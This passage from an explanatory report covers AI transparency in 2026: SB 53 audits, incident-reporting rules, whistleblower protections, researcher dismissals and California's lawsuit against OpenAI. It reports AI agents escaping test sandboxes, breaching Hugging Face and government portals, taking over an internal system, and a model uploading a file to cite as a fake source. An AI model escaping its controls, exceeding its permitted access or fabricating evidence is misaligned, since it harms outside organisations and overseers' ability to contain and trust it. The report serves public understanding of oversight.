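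The audit checks compliance with the rules on frameworks, published reports and redactions. It does not directly establish that a model is safe, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section of the law. State officials have a right to see only the redacted report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. That makes the auditor's independence important, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

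METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan has called the contracts between evaluators and developers a possible conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). In September, Newsom signed two laws that create standards for independent verifiers and a register of auditors, but neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit.

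### Proposed changes

OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026, a month after the breach. It asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal controls. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as a reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom complained about fragmented regulation without naming SB 53, although OpenAI had openly opposed SB 1047.

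OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face breach and at least some of Anthropic's incidents, but it depends on harm to a third party. The agents' message board and their takeover of an internal system were on OpenAI's own network, so they would probably not have counted as serious incidents even under OpenAI's proposed amendment.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. This would cover a model that takes over an internal system, even if staff stop it before anyone is harmed. It would also bring in many minor events that officials would have to sort. The extra work seems worthwhile for escapes from a test environment, since reports are most useful before harm occurs.

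California may widen its own definition. In September, Newsom asked a group of experts to consider how the definition could include the kind of loss of control seen in the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The group published its recommendations on 18 November. It wants companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours. It also proposes that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers no longer pick their own.

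Other recommendations would reveal more about how developers use AI internally. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they spend on automating AI development, one of the figures outsiders most lack. They would also undergo independent testing during training as well as at release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of this is law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The decision to sign or veto them will fall largely to Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra.

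The federal government has no equivalent law, and President Donald Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener still regards federal efforts to override state rules as a threat. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

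Federal officials see some unpublished information. Hatheway (2026) explains in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, the White House was also considering a plan for officials to examine new models before release, though not necessarily to block them. Such arrangements may help the government prepare for a dangerous model, but they do not give the public a right to the results.

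Congress could change this. In September, senators were drafting a bill that would require developers to submit to federal assessments, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. After the November elections, Wiblin argued in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks strong standalone legislation would struggle to get that many votes, but sees signs that compulsory incident reporting to Congress might get them.

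A federal reporting law could also reduce the information states receive. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule does not require companies to report to California. New York would also accept a federal rule, but companies would still have to send the state copies of their reports.

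## What can employees reveal, and what happens to those who do?

Regulators mostly see what companies write for them, but an employee can tell them what a company left out. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, but people use the word for four different acts: complaining inside the company, reporting to an authority, leaking to a journalist, and making a public statement on resigning. American law protects some internal complaints and some reports to authorities. It gives very little protection to people who leak or who criticise the company as they leave, although they are the most likely to inform the public.

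### Four ways to speak up

The same information can come out through more than one of these acts. Before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees complained internally by emailing executives about weak monitoring. Months later The New York Times saw the messages, presumably because somebody leaked them. The employees who complained had some chance of legal protection, but anyone who gave the messages to the newspaper had almost none.

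| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | California protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law, and some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Protection if the complaint concerns a suspected breach of the AI Act |
| Report to an authority | The same in California; New York also protects reports of serious dangers that are legal; no federal law specific to AI | The same, and the employee need not complain internally first |
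| Leak to a journalist | Almost none for private-sector staff | Only under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger or an authority's failure to act |
| Public statement on resigning | No special protection, and contracts may limit what the person says | The same conditions as for a leak, if the statement reveals a breach |

The United States has no general whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that private-sector protections generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. This is a serious limitation for AI, because many of the dangers that worry safety researchers come from legal conduct.

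The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further by protecting some people who go public. They qualify if they reported to an authority and it did not act within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. They may also go straight to the public if they have good reason to think that an authority would do nothing or that reporting to it would lead to retaliation.

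Someone who resigns no longer has a job to lose, but their confidentiality agreement usually still applies. They can therefore call the company reckless fairly safely, but could be sued for describing the failed test that led them to that opinion. This is probably why so many resignation statements offer opinions but few facts.

### What California's law protects

SB 53 added a whistleblower section to California's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw). The section bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" for making certain reports and from using contracts to prevent them from doing so.

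California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear which employees qualify. The definition could cover only part of the safety team, or it could cover anyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. Contractors are not protected, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes that weakened the bill.

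A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines that term. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack in which a person directs the model. A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading safety claim or a failure to report an incident. Under an older California law, employees who are not "covered" can report these violations too. LawAI sees this as a major success because any employee now has legal protection when telling the authorities that a company's published safety claims are false.

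The employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if nobody has broken the law, so the state may protect an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law, yet do nothing about it.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They have to send monthly updates to the person who used it, and show the complaints and responses every quarter to directors and senior officers, except those a complaint accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause", so SB 53 may not protect someone who sends an honest but poorly supported complaint if the company works out who sent it.

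In court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This is strong protection, since employees can rarely prove what their managers were thinking. A judge can also halt the punishment while the case continues. The state's fine offers much weaker protection because it is at most $10,000 per violation, and the companies may earn billions.

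The invented engineer's team found that a monitor missed nine of 50 staged escape attempts. If the system card said that the monitor had caught them all, and the claim mattered to catastrophic risk, any employee could report it to the attorney general. If the card was merely vague, the engineer could report the weakness only as a covered employee who reasonably believed that it created a catastrophic danger. The section does not protect an engineer who gives the figure to a reporter or an outside tester like METR, or who resigns and publishes it.

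SB 53 also does not apply to every AI company. In January 2026, LawAI found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the law's computing threshold for frontier developers. Anthropic has probably met it since, because one model above the threshold is enough and Jared Kaplan said that most, rather than all, of the company's 2026 models fell below it.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors at any company in any state. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national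 security, even if the danger falls short of 50 deaths.

An employee who won a case would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to take these rights away or force the dispute into private arbitration first. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. Even this bill would not protect leaks to journalists, though a member of Congress could publicise what an employee reports.

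The bill has wide support but is not law. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November.

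A House proposal from June also included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Lawmakers then split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the one on frontier safety was still waiting for a hearing in September. The original draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, so employees in those states have reason to check the details.

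### Reporting to the EU

Since 2 August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, according to the German article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*. If a company dismisses someone after a report, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive does not protect anyone who hacks into a system to gather evidence. People who report can be wrong about the facts and still be protected if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true and might show a violation, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

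The Commission's AI Office runs a secure inbox where insiders can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the office's deadlines for these reports: seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to say whether it can handle the case, and normally three months to describe what it has done. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that members of the public must identify themselves, and that their complaints form does not cover the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models.

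The protection has limits. The guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply it. It also depends on a suspected breach, and the AI Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for research, so an employee worried about such a model may have nothing to report. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work in California, and they may get little beyond confidentiality if they write to the EU inbox. When the inbox opened, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, drew a parallel with American regulators, which accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported.

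### From silence agreements to published policies

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed the terms, which included a ban on mentioning the agreement itself. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and released former employees from the promise. Sayidali and colleagues observe that press coverage made the company back down, and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

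In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism over risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

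Another dispute followed in July, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require permission before staff could speak to regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy was general and offered few specific protections. Complaints also went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit.

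Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce the ban against people who raised safety concerns. In October it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, that a complaint about the official in charge could go to the board, and that it would not use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It followed OpenAI in publishing a separate whistleblowing policy about a year later.

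Anthropic's promises were better than OpenAI's policy in two ways: they let employees bypass an official with a conflict of interest, and they expressly addressed public criticism. But they mainly covered breaches of a policy that Anthropic writes and can change, and a right to criticise the company does not include a right to publish its test results.

Neither company's staff can judge a reporting channel from its policy alone. Koch wants companies to publish how many people use their channels and what happens to the complaints. This information would show whether employees trust the channels enough to use them. OpenAI had not agreed to publish it when Transformer reported on the subject in late 2025. At least one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

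### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining work there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

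This was mostly a judgement on known facts. Anyone could already read that both companies were trying to automate AI research and that both thought it dangerous. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. That would be worth knowing, but the posts named nobody, so outsiders could not check it.

A more informative reply came from Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic. He said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's job gives this admission more weight than it would have from an outside critic. Coxon also wasn't obviously acting out of resentment. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Coxon told The Wall Street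 Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere. Coxon objected that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

An insider's judgement can matter politically even when it reveals no new facts. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) named the resignation as one source of pressure on Congress, along with AI leaders' calls for a slowdown. Other insiders have told their stories in video testimonies on frominside.ai and in a New York Magazine feature on people who had left AI companies. Such accounts help outsiders see how widely a worry is shared, but they reveal internal practices only when the speaker describes a particular test, decision or event.

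### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Some of this involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

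The three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach, although talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

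OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but they have some evidence on each side. All three had criticised OpenAI or warned about AI on social media for weeks before the dismissals. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Korbak had written about being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had plenty of earlier opportunities to dismiss them and many other critics on its staff, which suggests it wasn't simply trying to silence critics. But a company that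 wants to control what METR learns has a motive to enforce its information rules strictly, and only OpenAI knows how strictly it enforces them in less awkward cases.

In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said the complaint was about a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. It cited an unrelated accusation of sex discrimination, which the executive denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove this firing was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will draw their own conclusions.

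In their letter, the three researchers revealed some new facts, mostly about the dismissals and OpenAI's unfinished plans for outside safety assessors, but no hidden danger in a model. Their main warning was that the firings had discouraged open discussion of safety inside OpenAI. That could be true even if the company had good grounds for all three firings, because a colleague who doesn't know exactly what the researchers did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR less.

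SB 53 would probably not help them, because it does not protect disclosures to METR or to people at other companies. If they had sent the same information to the attorney general and met the law's other conditions, OpenAI could have faced the heavier burden of proof in court.

### Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports

At about the same time, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework. Few people probably knew more about how OpenAI turned its internal test results into public documents.

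The essay argued that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. According to Mint, Robinson called for AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and for new science to make sure more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it was working more with outside evaluators, catching bad behaviour earlier in training, and pausing training when necessary.

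Most of this was judgement too, but the essay included one detail about the company itself: Robinson could not remember meeting a single colleague with experience of making aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. Mowshowitz quotes a response from Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI and called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". That makes the claim about expertise fairly credible, though it rests on one person's memory rather than a survey of the staff.

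Robinson neither said the published reports were false nor listed what OpenAI had cut from them. Readers therefore learned that the person in charge of the 12 reports had lost confidence in the company, but not which passages to distrust.

### How often do employees expose wrongdoing?

There are better statistics on corporate fraud than on AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, more than the media or industry regulators (13% each), auditors (about 10%) or the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

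Employees were therefore important, but others exposed about five out of six of these frauds. The Hugging Face breach loosely fits this pattern. Of the nine main revelations in the months after it, only the one about ignored warnings came out through employees and the press. The rest came from the victim, from OpenAI and from invited investigators. But the revelation about the warnings showed what executives had known beforehand, which the official investigations had not established.

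Employees may matter more in AI than they did in these frauds. An outsider can sometimes detect false accounts by studying a company's published figures, but can't detect a failed safety test that the company never disclosed. AI employees may also find it harder to speak up. A fraud whistleblower can point to a law, while an AI researcher may be worried about something no law forbids. The study could also count only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows how many employees saw something and kept quiet.

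Employees who knew of fraud had good reason to keep quiet. Of those who exposed it and were named, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers from a fraud, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer no such reward. It would compensate people who suffer retaliation, but they would still bear most of the risk of speaking up.

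### The case for confidentiality

Companies have a reasonable case for stopping employees from publishing whatever they like. Like official disclosures, leaks can help rivals and attackers and discourage staff from keeping candid records, but the company cannot remove sensitive details from a leak first. Transformer notes that executives fear staff could release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". An employee may also disclose a problem without knowing that another team has already fixed it.

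These are good arguments against indiscriminate leaks, but poor ones against reports to an authority that can keep a secret. American federal law already lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The arguments are also weak against criticism, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers a company's secrets, and a promise never to disparage the company protects its reputation.

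Koch argues that good internal reporting channels also serve the company, because they catch problems early and give worried staff an alternative to the media. But a company can fix a problem after an internal complaint without telling anyone outside, so even an excellent channel may add nothing to what the public knows. The same is true of a confidential report to an authority that doesn't publish its findings.

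The "Right to Warn" letter proposed a sensible compromise. Employees would not release confidential information unnecessarily, and would first raise concerns through an anonymous process, if an adequate one existed, that reached the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise. Until such a process existed, they would remain free to tell the public. California now requires large developers to provide a complaints channel that reaches the directors, and it protects some reports to the authorities, but it gives employees no protected way to reach an independent expert organisation. METR is about as close to such an organisation as the industry has, and Korbak says he lost his job because of how he communicated with it.

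## What do courts, investigators and outside researchers bring out?

State investigators and opponents in a lawsuit can demand a company's internal documents, so they don't have to wait for the company or one of its employees to come forward. In 2026 OpenAI told California's attorney general, who was investigating the company, that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 such incidents.

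An attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena before deciding whether to sue. The subpoena orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions. If the company hands over too little, the state has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Investigators generally keep the material confidential unless they use it in a lawsuit.

Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Most of the material stays between the two sides, usually under a court order protecting confidential information. The public sees a document only when somebody files it with the court or shows it at a trial, and even then a judge can seal it.

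### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued on 16 November.

California makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.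 No court has yet ruled on either claim.

California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the two would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count far more, for example one for every customer it found OpenAI had misled.

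The evidence a lawsuit produces may matter more to outsiders than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow, who covers lawsuits against technology companies, agrees that court cases can reveal internal practices, but only if the two sides don't settle before trial.

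### What the 80 and the 27 mean

According to the state's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI reported about 80 cases to investigators and had made 27 public by the time of the lawsuit. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported more cases to investigators than outside researchers had found on their own.

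The public had heard about roughly a third of the cases if OpenAI used the same definition for both figures, but it may not have. The California Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), does not define "loss of control", so the cases could range from an agent that uploaded a file without permission to one that took over a server.

The announcement is also unclear about what OpenAI admitted. Bonta's office says in one place that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times, and in another it calls the Hugging Face breach one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". An agent can get out of control without attacking anyone, so the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. It is also a poor measure of scale, because it counts the Hugging Face breach, which involved about 700 agents, as one case.

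The figure also doesn't show how often OpenAI's tests go wrong, because that depends on how many tests it ran. Comparing it with the three break-ins that Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs would be misleading, because Anthropic was looking only for intrusions into real organisations' systems.

OpenAI told KQED, Myrow's station, that it had not identified another incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, so it may have left many of the remaining cases unpublished because they were minor. California disputes OpenAI's account, citing a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent allegedly hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The state also cites incidents involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

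The state also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent running on an unidentified internal model escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to the state, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If true, this is more informative than the total, because it suggests that OpenAI had improved more at noticing escapes than at stopping them.

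### The dispute over openness

California alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta argues that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

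This may be hard to prove. Some statements about safety are too vague to be false, and "ignored" is a more serious charge than "missed". OpenAI's description of its test environment in July as highly isolated is more specific, but whoever wrote it may not have known that agents had already taken over part of the system.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office complains in the announcement that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 losses of control.

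OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be true. The company chooses what to present in a briefing, but investigators with internal messages and logs can check whether what it presented is right. Seven weeks is also a short time to search and hand over a large company's records, so an incomplete response by November is only weak evidence of obstruction.

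OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The claim has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their models broke into systems they shouldn't have. But it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

### Incidents that outsiders made public first

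People outside a company can notice an escaped agent when it touches something they run or watch, such as a website or a public code repository, but they can't see an agent that misbehaves entirely on the developer's own network.

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring. Company officials knew about this and had chosen not to disclose it, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems only after others had made it public.

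OpenAI's explanation showed that it had a category for security breaches but no standard for deciding when to disclose unauthorised behaviour that fell short of one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company conceding that it was "past time" to define when and how it would share such incidents.

It published its answer, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that the framework covers behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then look at what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. They place each case on one of three tracks:

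| Track | Kind of case | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | None |

The framework should make it harder to keep something like the wiki episode quiet, because a case no longer has to be a security breach to qualify for disclosure. OpenAI says it will favour openness when it is unsure how much an incident matters. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers overrule them.

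But the cases that matter most to outsiders may take the longest to appear. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the reporting track that has no deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company may publish an early notice in such cases, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. It also decides for itself which cases qualify, though it has promised to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

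The six reports that OpenAI released with the framework show how much faster the new deadlines would be. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when staff discovered the problems. They found several on 25 May, and the public heard about them 16 weeks later. Under the 12-day limit, OpenAI would have published them by mid-June.

The deadlines don't help if nobody notices the problem. In one case discovered in May, a model had found the right answer to a question about lakes, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source. This appears to have happened in October 2025, so it may have gone unnoticed for about seven months.

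OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were a first selection and did not reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers. It kept publishing, and in late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### What private lawsuits have put on record

Copyright cases have revealed more about training data than the developers' own reports. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued the company for copying their books. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, beginning in 2021. In 2024 the company hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project and began buying printed books in bulk. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

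The judge found that training on books was lawful but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle (Mondaq's *AI Reporter*, 2025). The settlement prevented a trial, but some documents came out afterwards. In one that the court unsealed in early 2026, staff planning the scanning project had written that they did not want it known.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another group of authors obtained internal messages about Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books. Meta's staff had called it "a dataset we know to be pirated" and worried that press coverage would weaken the company's position with regulators. According to a memo, the team received approval to use it after the question was escalated to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

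Meta asked to keep much of this sealed. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was designed to "avoid negative publicity" and not to protect business secrets. The authors lost the main part of their case that June because they had not produced enough evidence that Meta's use of the books hurt their sales, but by then the messages were public. Even a weak lawsuit can reveal a lot if it reaches discovery and the judge is sceptical about sealing.

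Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has mostly revealed how its leaders behaved. Musk, who co-founded the company, accuses it of abandoning its charitable mission. In sworn testimony in October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed a 52-page memo he had written for some directors before the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". When the board dismissed him, it told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with it. The memo shows what some directors had read but does not prove the accusation, and Sutskever said much of its material came from another executive.

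The case went to trial in spring 2026. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations said the trial was revealing new evidence about OpenAI's governance and asked Bonta to reconsider the deal that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company. Evidence from a private lawsuit can thus reach outsiders who have their own reasons to act.

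Companies can use the same powers against their critics. During the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had supported SB 53, and the Midas Project, another group critical of the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded Encode's communications with legislators and former OpenAI employees about SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk or other competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, such subpoenas may make former employees less willing to talk to advocacy groups, because the company's lawyers could obtain the messages.

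### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business, as Anthropic did in October 2026. Investors can sue if the description is seriously misleading, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. This gives the company some protection but makes it hard for readers to tell which risks are serious. A general warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe also adds little, because the leading developers have given the same warning for years.

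Investors can object when a company describes a problem that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet. The company had told them that its risks had not materially changed, even though staff had found a flaw exposing users' data. An AI company that warned investors its agents might escape, when it knew they already had, could face a similar claim.

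Even so, securities law protects investors, so a company need not mention a failed safety test that is unlikely to affect their decisions, even if it would greatly interest everyone else. A company that stays private doesn't need a prospectus, and as of September 2026, OpenAI had delayed its public share sale.

### Who can sue, and what it does to candour

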